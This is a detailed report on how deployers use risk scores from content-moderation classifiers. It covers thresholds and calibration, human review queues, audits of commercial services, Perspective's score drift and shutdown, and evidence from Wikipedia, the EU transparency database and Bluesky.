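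The base rate also affects calibration. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a dataset that was half toxic. Even a classifier perfectly calibrated on such data will give scores that are too high on a site where toxicity is rare.

Elkan proves a formula for correcting this, which is easiest to follow using odds, p ÷ (1 − p). When the base rate drops from 50% to 1%, the odds that an item is harmful fall by a factor of 99. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 on the balanced data, but odds of 1 to 11 on the real site, a probability of about 0.08. To act at a true probability of 0.05, the children's app would need a threshold of about 0.83. The forum would need a threshold of about 0.995 to act at its own chosen probability. The formula assumes that only the proportions have changed and that the toxic and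 harmless comments are otherwise like those in the original data, which may well be false for a new product with different users.

### Sending doubtful cases to people

Conversation AI, the research effort behind Perspective, advised early users against automated moderation because its models made too many errors. A common alternative uses two thresholds. The deployer allows content that scores below the lower one, blocks content that scores above the upper one, and has a person check the rest.

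Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, work out which items are most worth a human review. If false positives and false negatives are equally bad, the software's best guess about an item is wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller, where p is the probability that the item is harmful. This is highest at 0.5, so a deployer with a limited number of reviews should start with the items closest to 0.5 and work outwards. Each further review helps less, because the software is more likely to have been right about that item anyway.

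The same reasoning works when the costs differ. A review is worth the smaller of the two expected costs, p × (cost of a miss) or (1 − p) × (cost of a wrong block), so it is worth most at the deployer's own threshold. Suppose a review costs 0.5 on the same scale. The children's app should then send items with a probability of harm between 0.025 and 0.5 to a person, while the forum should send those between 0.5 and 0.75. A message with a 0.6 probability of harm would go to a moderator on the forum, but the app would block it without review.

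These bands are somewhat idealised because Muric and Minton assume perfectly calibrated scores and reviewers who never make mistakes. A fallible reviewer makes each review less valuable. Better calibration can also reduce the number of reviews needed. In *UniGuard* (2026), a classifier decides only when its confidence is high enough and otherwise passes the item to a person or a stronger model. The version trained for better calibration could decide substantially more items by itself.

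### Milder actions at lower scores

So far the only automatic action has been blocking, but a deployer can take others, and each does some harm when it isn't needed. For the student who typed "I want to harm myself" into the homework app, suppose the deployer scores the harm of each mistake: 100 for failing to help a student in danger, 1 for showing a crisis line to someone who doesn't need it, and 25 for alerting a counsellor needlessly. If the deployer considers each action separately, it should show the crisis line when the risk score is above about 0.01 and alert the counsellor when it is above 0.2.

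Software for online discussions has used graded responses of this kind. Discourse, which makes forum software, suggested warning people before they submit a possibly toxic post, at a score of about 0.85, and flagging submitted posts for moderators at a slightly higher threshold. Coral, which makes comment software for news sites, set its default threshold at 0.8. Commenters above it could revise their comment, and the software held the revision for a moderator if it was still above the threshold. Having to rephrase a harmless comment is a small nuisance compared with losing it, so it makes sense to require less evidence for a warning than for a block.

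Platforms can also restrict a post without deleting it, by adding an age barrier or warning label, holding it temporarily, or leaving it out of recommendations. For phishing, Bista and colleagues propose that analysts check moderately suspicious emails and specialists check more suspicious ones. The software would automatically block only the most suspicious emails, and staff could reverse any block.

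The severity of the harm matters as well as the severity of the action. The developer with the skull pictures was right to consider a separate threshold for each category, because missing sexual content involving a child is far worse than missing a picture of a weapon.

### Counting flags per account

A deployer can also wait for a pattern of flags before it acts against a person. One use OpenAI suggests for its scores is intervening with accounts that submit flagged content. Several flags are much stronger evidence than one, at least if the classifier's mistakes are independent.

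Suppose each user posts ten comments and Perspective has the same error rates as on Civil Comments. A user who posts nothing toxic has about a 0.4% chance of getting three or more flags, while an abuser whose comments are toxic half the time has about an 85% chance. If 1% of users are such abusers and the rest post nothing toxic, about 70% of the accounts with three or more flags belong to abusers, but only about 11% of individual flags are correct.

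Real mistakes are less independent than this. An audit by Hartmann and colleagues found that moderation services often flag harmless text because it contains words such as "gay" or a reclaimed slur. Someone who regularly writes about their own identity could therefore reach three flags because the service repeats the same mistake.

The rule also has to account for how much each user posts, since a harmless user with 100 comments would get about three false flags on average. Waiting for a third flag is too late if the first message can do serious damage.

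### When the review queue fills up

The number of reviewers limits human review. If the site in the bottom row of the table receives its 10,000 comments every day, it gets about 406 flags a day. A single moderator who can check 200 a day falls further behind every day. The site can raise its threshold until the moderator can keep up, but it is then basing the threshold on its staffing rather than on the harm its mistakes cause.

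Small changes in the error rate also have a large effect on the workload. Bista and colleagues give the example of a security team that handles 50,000 emails a day, of which 1% are phishing. If the share of legitimate emails flagged rises from 1% to 1.5%, analysts have to check about 750 harmless emails a day instead of 500.

Human reviewers can check only a tiny fraction of what users post on the largest platforms. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook's 2023 figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts per reviewer per month. They argue that fixed review bands are inefficient because the numbers of posts and available reviewers vary. During a surge, a fixed band sends reviewers more posts than they can check, and harmful posts may stay up while they wait for review. In a quiet period, reviewers have time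 to check posts just outside the band as well.

They solve this by making the band depend on the queue. The software sends a post for review only if the expected harm from leaving the decision to the classifier outweighs the delay the review would cause other posts. It estimates that delay from the number of similar posts already waiting, so when the queue is long, the expected harm must be higher to justify a review. In their simulations, this did substantially better than rules that ignored the queue.

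A deployer must also decide which items to review first. The riskiest item isn't always the best choice, because a reviewer may be unable to do anything about it or may need an hour to settle it. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) makes this argument about checking AI answers for errors, and proposes ranking them by risk, likely impact, whether a reviewer can intervene and how much effort the review takes. When reviewers could check 20% of the answers, this ranking and one based on risk alone nearly tied on one measure of wrong answers reaching users. The broader ranking did better on a second measure, but that result depends on assumptions about which kinds of error a reviewer can fix.

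Reviewing only doubtful cases also makes scores harder to calibrate, because reviewers' decisions provide the labels a deployer needs to check them. If reviewers never see anything below the lower threshold, the deployer can't learn how much harm it is missing there. Lykouris and Weng therefore reserve some reviews for posts whose labels would improve later decisions, even if those posts wouldn't otherwise justify a review. They allow only one such post in the queue at a time, so that collecting labels doesn't use up reviewers' time.

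## How accurate and stable are the signals?

A threshold is useful only if harmful content usually scores higher than harmless content and the same text gets about the same score a month later. Commercial classifiers distinguish harmful from harmless content fairly well for blunt abuse in English, but much less well for hate expressed without slurs. Perspective's scores for the same text were not stable over time, and they often changed without warning to its users.

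### An audit of five services

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann and colleagues audited Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation endpoint and Perspective. They sent the five services more than five million queries between March and August 2024, using four public datasets of English text labelled as hateful or harmless. Civil Comments contains fairly long reader comments, and HateXplain contains short posts in which the hate is mostly explicit. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) and ToxiGen, which was partly written by a language model, focus on implicit hate. Such text attacks a group without slurs or threats, for example by claiming that a person's worth depends on the melanin in their skin.

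The first of the audit's three experiments measured how often each service was wrong. Each cell below shows the percentage of harmless texts that the service flagged, followed by the percentage of hateful or toxic texts that it missed. The published figures for OpenAI on ToxiGen are inconsistent, so they are not in the table.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
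| Amazon | 7.5 / 8.1 | 44.2 / 20.0 | 12.9 / 25.1 | 7.2 / 51.9 |
| Google | 58.4 / 1.8 | 76.8 / 4.0 | 50.3 / 22.4 | 39.1 / 35.5 |
| Microsoft | 20.4 / 28.1 | 61.2 / 10.3 | 32.0 / 42.0 | 16.4 / 63.9 |
| OpenAI | 17.1 / 25.6 | 41.1 / 8.9 | 9.0 / 53.4 | – |
| Perspective | 3.3 / 20.9 | 42.3 / 20.6 | 21.8 / 55.0 | 1.2 / 75.4 |

No service did well on every dataset. Perspective rarely flagged harmless text in ToxiGen, but it missed three quarters of the hateful text. Google's service missed very little in Civil Comments, but only because it flagged most of the harmless comments too. On HateXplain, every service flagged at least 41% of the harmless posts. Perspective's good result on Civil Comments may overstate its accuracy, because Jigsaw, which develops Perspective, also published that dataset.

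Some of these errors come from badly placed thresholds. The audit also measured how well each service ranks content, using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen hateful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%. Perspective's AUC on ToxiGen was 82.9%, but it classified only 61.6% of the texts correctly. OpenAI's AUC on SBIC was 81.1%, and its accuracy was 67.4%. AUC and accuracy aren't directly comparable, but if the scores of hateful and harmless texts follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 82.9% allows an accuracy of about 75% at the best threshold. Perspective's scores therefore seem to have contained a good deal of information about implicit hate that the audit's threshold discarded.

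Accuracy also varied by group. The services were most accurate on text about women and least accurate on text about LGBTQIA+, disabled and Jewish people. In the most extreme case, Google's service flagged 385 of the 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people. Only 200 of the 400 were hateful, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. The services were more likely to miss hate against disabled, Asian and Latino people.

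One possible explanation is that the texts about some groups were harder to judge, so the second experiment changed only the group. Hartmann and colleagues took sentences such as "Being gay is great", swapped in a word for the majority group ("straight"), and compared the two scores. They used 34 pairs of words, in about 26,000 pairs of artificial sentences and 9,000 pairs based on real posts.

Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised the score on every service. The average difference for "gay" was 0.24. A difference of that size would take a harmless sentence that scores 0.30 with "straight" to 0.54 with "gay", so a deployer that blocks at 0.5 would block only the version with "gay". Words for Latino people mostly scored slightly lower than the corresponding words for white people. OpenAI's service showed the least bias in this experiment.

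In the third experiment, the researchers masked parts of each misclassified text to find which words had caused the mistake. Identity words pushed harmless texts towards a flag, and cheerful words such as "lucky" and "brave" helped hateful texts avoid one. Two of the researchers then read a sample of about 2,000 mistakes. Depending on the service, between 9% and 35% of the false positives described something hateful without endorsing it, as a student's history essay might. Another 6% to 9% were replies that argued against hate.

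The two readers also disagreed with some of the datasets' labels. They thought that 2% to 13% of each service's supposed false positives really were hateful, and that 7% to 12% of its supposed misses weren't. The true error rates are therefore probably somewhat lower than the table shows. But the audit used only texts whose labellers had agreed, which leaves out many of the hard cases a real moderator sees.

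OpenAI has replaced the model in the audit, text-moderation-001, with one that also handles images, and Perspective, another of the five services, is about to close. Amazon and Microsoft didn't disclose which model versions they were running in 2024, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the audit's results for those two services still apply.

### What OpenAI publishes about its classifier

OpenAI reported the accuracy of its current classifier in its June 2026 document for developers, using AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier catches. The curve shows precision against recall at every possible threshold, and the area under it summarises how good the trade-offs between them are.

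| Category (text only) | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.950 |
| Violence | 0.875 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.872 |
| Self-harm | 0.841 |
| Harassment | 0.832 |
| Self-harm intent | 0.826 |
| Graphic violence | 0.822 |
| Hate | 0.790 |
| Illicit advice | 0.747 |
| Illicit advice involving violence or weapons | 0.725 |
| Threatening hate | 0.711 |
| Self-harm instructions | 0.673 |
| Threatening harassment | 0.637 |

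A perfect classifier has an AUPRC of 1. One that guesses at random scores about the base rate, which is the share of test items that are harmful, so 0.10 if a tenth are harmful and 0.01 if a hundredth are. OpenAI doesn't give the base rates, so the table is hard to interpret. The classifier appears to be weakest on threats and on instructions for self-harm, which are among the worst things for a deployer to miss. But these may also be the rarest categories in the test data, and a rarer category tends to get a lower AUPRC even when the classifier separates harmful from harmless items equally well.

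A deployer also can't tell from these figures how well OpenAI's yes-or-no flags perform, because AUPRC covers all thresholds and each flag uses only one. The business behind the homework app can't use the 0.826 score for self-harm intent to work out how many students in danger the flag would miss, or how many others it would flag. It would have to label some of its own users' messages to find out. There are no figures for images.

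OpenAI's evaluations also date from the model's release on 26 September 2024, and OpenAI says they don't cover more recent datasets or models. The text that deployers now check with the classifier, including output from OpenAI's current models, may be quite different from the text used in those evaluations.

### Do different systems agree?

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, gave the same sentences to seven systems: Perspective, the moderation endpoints of OpenAI and Mistral, and four general-purpose language models. They built about 1.3 million sentences, most of them hateful, from templates that combined 125 groups with stock insults and calls to action.

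Average scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's endpoint. The gaps were wider for some targets. For the same insults aimed at "woke people", Mistral's endpoint averaged 0.94 and OpenAI's averaged 0.42. Systems agreed most about sexual orientation, race and gender, and least about education, class and interest groups such as animal rights activists, which many hate speech policies don't protect. The Annenberg School for Communication, where both researchers work, reports that Mistral's endpoint and Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated a slur as harmful even in a compliment, while other systems gave more weight to the whole sentence.

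Two classifiers can rank every sentence in the same order but give different scores because they use different parts of the scale. Recalibration would fix that. Fasching and Lelkes treat the wide spread of OpenAI's scores as inconsistency, but it might also mean that OpenAI's classifier draws distinctions that Mistral's doesn't. Half of the Mistral endpoint's scores lay within a range of only 0.014. In either case, a deployer that switches services and keeps its old threshold could start blocking far more or far less content.

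The researchers deliberately gave the language models no definition of hate speech, but models seem to agree more when they get one. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave several models the moderation policy of Bluesky, a social network, and asked them to classify real posts. Two open-weight models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, usually chose the same label, even on posts that Bluesky had already moderated, where agreement was lowest. When two members of the team reviewed the cases where the models differed, they often couldn't agree on which model was right. So at least some disagreement between classifiers comes from policies that reasonable people read differently.

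### Can classifiers follow a deployer's own policy?

The Bluesky test is a useful check on how well classifiers apply a written policy, because it included 1,000 randomly chosen posts, of which Majumdar and colleagues judged only 2.7% unsafe. Each model in the table had Bluesky's full policy.

| System | Share of flags that were correct | Share of unsafe posts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 55% | 67% |
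| GPT-5.6 | 31% | 58% |
| Llama 4 | 30% | 83% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 16% | 50% |
| Shieldstral | 7% | 96% |
| Bluesky's own moderation | 100% | 12% |

The two specialised safety classifiers did worse than the general-purpose models. Llama Guard 4 is a version of Llama 4 that Meta trained further to detect unsafe content, yet it caught fewer unsafe posts than Llama 4 and raised more false alarms. It did even worse when it used its own categories instead of Bluesky's policy, and flagged 15% of a separate set of safe posts from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities. This isn't quite a fair test of Llama Guard, which Meta built to check conversations with AI models, but a deployer might well use it on posts. The percentages of unsafe posts caught are also rough because they are based on fewer than 30 unsafe posts.

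Shieldstral, a classifier that answers a yes-or-no question written by the deployer, such as whether a text promotes violence, did much worse on random Bluesky posts than in its developers' own tests. *Shieldstral* (2026) reports an average F1, which combines precision and recall, of 84.9% on public text benchmarks. In the Bluesky test, its F1 was 91% on posts that Bluesky had already moderated, most of which were unsafe, and 13% on random posts. Low base rates account for part of that drop, as they would for any classifier. But Shieldstral also flagged about a third of the harmless random posts, so it was much too sensitive for ordinary traffic at its default threshold of 0.5.

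The general-purpose models flagged roughly half as many posts when the policy included rules about what each category covers and which exceptions apply, and their F1 improved by up to 25%. Deployers that give a model only a list of category names can therefore expect many more false alarms.

Exceptions are difficult for classifiers, though. The homework business might prohibit detailed descriptions of suicide except in discussions of a set text, but still require a crisis line in those discussions if the student mentions their own feelings. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested models on rules of this kind, using 1,000 AI-generated conversations. A model had to name every rule that a conversation broke, typically five or six from a longer list, and its answer counted as correct only if it included all the broken rules and no others.

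With independent rules, GPT-5.5 got 54.0% of the lists exactly right, and the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model got 38.6%. When the researchers added exceptions and conditions, GPT-5.5 fell to 35.3% and gpt-oss-safeguard to 2.0%. When they also rewrote the policies in invented terminology, the scores fell to 12.9% and 0.2%. These tests are harder than most real uses, because few policies use invented words and a deployer that only needs to know whether a message breaks any rule can tolerate a list with one mistake.

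Much of gpt-oss-safeguard's difficulty came from handling the whole policy at once. Its score on policies with exceptions rose from 2.0% to 42.3% when Zhang and colleagues asked it about one rule at a time, along with any rules that affected that rule. A deployer can do the same but has to run the classifier once for every rule.

Checking an AI agent's actions against a policy seems even harder for classifiers trained on fixed categories. In *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025), most versions of two such classifier families, Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, were less than 60% accurate at judging whether an agent's actions complied with a supplied policy. Llama Guard 4 was 42% accurate, about the same as if it had labelled everything a violation.

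Comparisons between classifiers also depend on who labelled the test data. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) points out that widely used safety benchmarks apply inconsistent criteria, so the same judgment can be scored as correct on one and wrong on another. Deployers can avoid this problem by testing classifiers on a sample they have labelled themselves.

### Languages other than English

Much less evidence is available for languages other than English. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. A deployer using any normal threshold would have blocked the English word but published the Hindi one. Perspective also rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. A single threshold for all languages would therefore have been too lenient for some users and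 too strict for others.

OpenAI says its current model is more accurate than the previous one across forty languages, but its document for developers gives no results by language. *Bielik Guard* (2026), a paper on a classifier made for Polish, reports that Qwen3Guard, a family of open-weight classifiers, supports 119 languages. Support means only that the classifiers accept a language, and their accuracy could still vary widely among the 119.

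Published tests can misstate how accurate these signals are. *Digital Guardians* (2025) tested OpenAI's endpoint on reader comments from German newspapers and counted any overall flag as a finding of hate speech. The flag also covers self-harm and sexual content, so the test could count a comment about suicide as a false alarm about hate even if OpenAI had classified it correctly.

### What happened when Perspective changed

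Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, partly to correct biases researchers had found. It told users that it couldn't announce every update and that scores might change without notice. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured how scores had changed by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 100,000 sentences from the web. Other researchers had scored the dataset with Perspective by September 2020.

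The dataset splits each sentence into an opening, which researchers use to prompt a language model, and a continuation. Perspective rated 21,744 of the openings as toxic in 2020, but only 11,676 in February 2023. That is a fall of about 46%, although the paper gives 49%. About 10,000 openings went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way.

Changes to Perspective also affected comparisons between AI models. HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford, ranked 37 language models partly by how often Perspective rated their output as toxic. HELM had scored the models at different times, so the ranking mixed results from different versions of Perspective. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs in April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old, and 24 models changed position. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd.

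For a deployer, a change like this has the same effect as moving the threshold. RealToxicityPrompts included 25,000 sentences that originally scored 0.75 or higher. After the rescoring, only 5,228 sentences in the whole dataset scored that high. A publisher that blocked everything scoring 0.75 or higher would have blocked about 80% less of this text in 2023 than in 2020, with no change to its settings or to what people wrote.

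The new scores may well have been better, since the old model flagged a lot of harmless text. But the publisher couldn't have known this from the number of flags, because a drop could mean fewer false alarms, more missed abuse or politer commenters. Any curve the publisher had fitted to turn scores into probabilities would also have been out of date.

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmarks like HELM keep a control set, a fixed collection of texts that they rescore regularly. Deployers can do the same. If the homework business sends the same 500 labelled messages to the classifier every week, any real change in the scores must come from the classifier. The business can then use the labels to check whether the classifier has become better or worse, and choose a new threshold. Without such a set, it might notice the change only when the counsellor stopped receiving alerts.

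Hartmann and colleagues criticise OpenAI for a similar arrangement. Developers call its classifier by the name `omni-moderation-latest`, and OpenAI can change the model behind that name. The classifier may have been more stable than Perspective, because in June 2026 OpenAI was still describing the September 2024 model. An open-weight classifier changes only when the deployer replaces it, although its accuracy can still decline as people invent new slurs and coded phrases. If the deployer writes the policy, rewording it can also shift the results, so it makes sense to record each version.

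Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says Perspective will run until 31 December 2026 and then close, cites lower demand for standalone tools of this kind, and offers no direct help with moving to a replacement. Deployers can't simply transfer their thresholds to another service, for the reasons Fasching and Lelkes found. But while both services are running, a deployer can score the same comments with each and choose a new threshold that gives acceptable results. After Perspective closes, the deployer will need human labels to do this unless it has saved its old scores.

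Researchers face a larger loss. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, and nobody will be able to rerun the scoring in them. The team has released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, so that people can at least compare new classifiers with it. They argue that any successor should have numbered versions, a clear statement of what it measures, and published results for each language. They believe no available classifier has both proper versioning and a clear enough statement of scope.

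They also warn against concluding that Perspective was worse than its competitors. Its faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published model descriptions, training data and its own tests for bias, and much less is known about services whose owners publish little.

### Which faults can a deployer correct?

A deployer can correct faults in how it uses the scores, for example by lowering a threshold that lets through too much implicit hate or by setting a separate threshold for each language. It can also work around limits on the input if it knows about them. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text, which its documentation didn't mention. An abusive sentence at the end of a long comment therefore had no effect on the score. A deployer could have fixed this by splitting long comments into parts.

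Changing the threshold can't fix a classifier that ranks texts poorly. The audit measured how well scores ranked hateful texts above harmless ones for each group, where guessing would give 50%. On ToxiGen texts, Google's service got 49% for those about Jewish people and 41% for those about disabled people. With scores like these, raising the threshold reduces false alarms only by missing more hate. The deployer needs a different classifier, or people to review this content without relying on the score.

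Deployers can correct some of the errors caused by missing context. Perspective scored each text without information about who wrote it, to whom, or in reply to what. If it flagged a reclaimed slur, a moderator who knew the community could overrule it. But a threat that looked harmless out of context and got a low score would probably never reach a moderator. The deployer's knowledge of context therefore helps much more with false positives than with false negatives, unless the deployer also checks some low-scoring content or acts on user reports.

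Giving the classifier more context might help, but it can also introduce new errors. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) added signs of the speaker's ethnicity to texts and found that this sometimes changed whether language models classified the text as hateful. How often this happened varied by ethnicity, and larger models were less affected. A deployer that adds information about its users should compare the classifier's results with and without that information before relying on them.

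Other faults lie entirely with the provider. A deployer can detect an unannounced update with a control set, but it can't go back to the old model or change how the provider labelled the training data. Jigsaw's definition of toxicity combined rudeness and driving people away, but its instructions let labellers mark a comment as toxic if either applied. Jigsaw also never documented who the labellers were. A deployer that found Perspective flagging too much African-American English could measure the problem on its own site, but it couldn't find out whether the labellers, their instructions or the choice of training text had caused it.

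## What do recipients do with risk signals in practice?

There doesn't seem to be a public study of how many deployers request moderation scores or what they do with them. *AprielGuard* (2025), a paper on safeguards for AI models, calls the moderation services from Jigsaw, OpenAI and Microsoft widely used, but a deployer can use a service heavily and still ignore its results. Jigsaw's figure of 500 million Perspective requests a day also includes every request, whether the publisher held high-scoring comments for review or discarded the scores.

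OpenAI can't see what deployers do with its scores, and deployers have little reason to publish that information. Outsiders therefore can't tell what share of self-harm flags lead to any action, and any judgment about how well deployers handle enforcement has to account for the missing data.

The nearest evidence comes from other organisations that received risk signals and left some record of what they did next.

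### Flags on Wikipedia

ORES (Objective Revision Evaluation Service) was a machine learning system that estimated the probability that an edit to Wikipedia was damaging, but it did not remove edits itself. Anyone could get its scores through a public API, and Wikipedia's communities and toolmakers used them in different ways. Huggle, a tool for fighting vandalism, fed the score into its own model and listed the most suspicious edits first. On some language editions, bots undid edits that scored above a high threshold. RCFilters put a coloured flag next to suspicious edits in the list of recent changes and left the decision to whoever was reading the list. Editors had to switch it on in their preferences and could choose which colours to see.

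*Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2021) measured how much these flags changed editors' behaviour on 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020. An edit that scores just above a threshold is hardly more likely to be damaging than one just below it, but only the higher one gets the flag. The study compared edits within 0.03 of each threshold, counting those that another editor reverted (undid) within 48 hours and allowing for the gradual rise in reverts as scores increase. Any sudden jump in reverts at the threshold should then be due to the flag.

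The table shows their estimates for English Wikipedia. Each cell gives the share of edits that editors reverted just below the threshold, then just above it.

| Flag | All editors | Unregistered editors | Registered editors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | about 6% → 17% | 13.5% → 19.2% | 4.6% → 14.3% |
| Likely damaging | about 25% → 47% | 33.5% → 50.2% | 15.5% → 44.5% |
| Very likely damaging | about 73% → 80% | – | – |

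The two lower flags had very large effects for flags that blocked nothing and marked edits hardly different from the unflagged ones just below each threshold. Editors still left more than half of the edits just above the "likely damaging" threshold in place, so they weren't simply obeying the flags. The highest flag could change less because editors were already reverting most of those edits. The estimate of its effect is also less reliable because some of the bots used the same threshold.

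The flags also changed whose edits got attention. Wikipedia's moderators tend to be suspicious of people who edit without an account. Just below the "likely damaging" threshold, they reverted edits by unregistered editors more than twice as often as edits with similar scores by registered editors, but just above it the two rates were fairly close. The flag seems to have drawn attention to damage by people the moderators would otherwise have trusted. It did so even though ORES was biased against unregistered editors, presumably because the moderators were more biased against them than the model was.

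But the pattern wasn't consistent. At the "very likely damaging" threshold, the flag had a slightly stronger effect on unregistered editors. TeBlunthuis and colleagues also compared registered editors with and without a profile page, since a missing page is a sign of a newcomer. At the "maybe damaging" threshold, the flag raised reverts from 5.6% to 18.1% for people without a page, but only from 4% to 7.4% for people with one. The flag therefore widened this gap, even though it had narrowed another. One explanation the researchers offer is that moderators weren't especially suspicious of people without profile pages to begin with, so there was little human bias for the flag to correct.

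To check whether the increase in reverts meant more mistakes, the researchers measured how often a third editor undid a revert, which suggests that the community thought it was wrong. For unregistered editors, the share of reverts later undone fell from 3.08% to 2.81% at the "likely damaging" threshold and from 3.33% to 2.92% at the "very likely damaging" one. They found no clear change for this group at the lowest threshold, or for editors without profile pages at any threshold. The improvements are small, and undone reverts are a rough measure because many bad reverts probably go unnoticed, but there is no sign that the flags made editors careless.

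I think this is the best evidence that a signal without a block can matter.

The study applies most directly to deployers whose staff already read the content and can act with one click, as Wikipedia's editors do. An app with no moderators has nobody to notice a flag. The study also can't show how much the flags increased reverts overall. Editors have limited time, so they may have given flagged edits some of the attention they would otherwise have given to edits just below the threshold.

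### What large platforms report in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to file a record of each decision to restrict content. Each record has separate fields for whether software detected the content and whether software made the decision. These fields roughly match the distinction between detection and enforcement.

The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* lists 3.8 billion records from 367 platforms over a 180-day period, and classes 43% of the decisions as fully automated. That share is a poor guide to decisions about harmful speech or images, because a few online marketplaces file most of the records. According to *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, a site that reanalyses the data, Google Shopping alone removes hundreds of millions of products a month.

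Figures for individual platforms are more useful. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the records that eight platforms filed for July to December 2025 with the platforms' own transparency reports. The table covers actions that platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their terms, except in the last column, where the entries for platforms other than Snapchat, YouTube and LinkedIn cover all the records each platform filed.

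| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's own report | Automation according to the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million | No fully automated decisions |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million | 91% fully automated |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million | 99% detected by people, with partly automated decisions |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million | No fully automated decisions |
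| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million | Roughly matches its own report |
| YouTube, excluding adverts | 0.2 million | 30.0 million | Much less than in its own report |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million | Much less than in its own report |
| X | None | 20.9 million | Almost none |

Much of the apparent difference in automation between TikTok and Meta's Facebook and Instagram may come from what each company means by "fully automated". TikTok appears to let software make nearly all its moderation decisions, while Facebook and Instagram appear to involve a person in every one. However, Meta describes extensive automated moderation in its own reports, and Facebook's two sets of figures roughly agreed when Trujillo and colleagues counted partly automated decisions as automated.

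Other entries are harder to explain. According to Pinterest's records, people found almost all the moderated content, but its own report describes very high levels of full automation. X's records show people handling nearly every case, mostly involving synthetic media, on the day the content appeared. Trujillo and colleagues consider this implausible. The accuracy figures in the platforms' own reports are also puzzling. YouTube reported a recall of 0.0015 for its automated moderation of user content, which would mean that it caught about one harmful item in 700. More likely, YouTube calculated the figure differently from the other platforms.

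These problems persisted in 2024. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) analysed the database's first 100 days, and Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, repeated the analysis on records from July to October 2024. On average, platforms gave a vague catch-all reason for about 43% of decisions in the first period and 41% in the second. X still reported that people made 99% of its decisions with no delay.

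The records occasionally show a platform handling a sensitive case differently. On 11 September 2024, LinkedIn acted on an unusual number of comments for election misinformation. It recorded almost all of these decisions as manual and made them about 45 days after users posted the comments. Tessa and colleagues could identify this episode only because LinkedIn used a specific category instead of the catch-all.

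The database contains only decisions to act, which is a more basic limitation as evidence about deployers and one that better reporting wouldn't fix. If a platform's classifier flags 1,000 videos and the platform restricts 100, the database gets 100 records and nothing about the other 900 flags. The records can therefore show roughly how platforms divide work between software and people when they act, but not how often they ignore a signal. The two automation fields also don't show whether the platform built the classifier or bought it from another company.

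### Labels on Bluesky

Bluesky, a social network with about 41 million users at the end of 2025, is closer to the arrangement between OpenAI and the homework app because it gets some of its signals from another company, Hive. Bluesky (2026) says it sends Hive every uploaded image and video for assessment. Bluesky's software then uses Hive's verdicts to apply labels such as "adult" or "graphic-media" automatically. Users can choose to hide content with a given label, put a warning over it, or show it as normal. Bluesky therefore decides in advance which verdicts produce which labels, and leaves much of the remaining decision to its users.

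Bluesky applied 16.5 million labels in 2025, about 95% of them automatically. It relied on software or people depending on the type of harm:

| Label | Number applied in 2025 | Applied by people |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 10.79 million | 1% |
| Nudity | 389,000 | 18% |
| Rude | 295,000 | 100% |
| Intolerant | 60,000 | 100% |
| Self-harm | 21,000 | 8% |
| Threat | 16,000 | 100% |

Outsiders can partly check Bluesky's account of where it uses human reviewers, because Bluesky publishes its labels as a public log. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, measured the time between a post and its label. The median was 7.1 seconds for pornography and 8.4 days for rudeness, which fits that account. Human judgment was also slow enough that most people who were going to read a rude reply had probably read it long before the label appeared.

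Bluesky's response also depended on how serious it considered the harm. It applied 14.2 million labels for adult content but removed fewer than 2,000 items, because it allows adult content that is labelled. For disrespectful posts, it applied 295,000 "rude" labels and made 32,000 removals. For child safety, it removed 30,236 items or accounts, and people reviewed nearly 99% of those cases. Its other automated detection works much like the two-threshold system described earlier.

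Labelling is a sensible response when a classifier makes many mistakes, because users can still see a wrongly labelled picture. Bluesky says people upload about half a million posts with images or video a day, so a 1% error rate could affect 5,000 of them.

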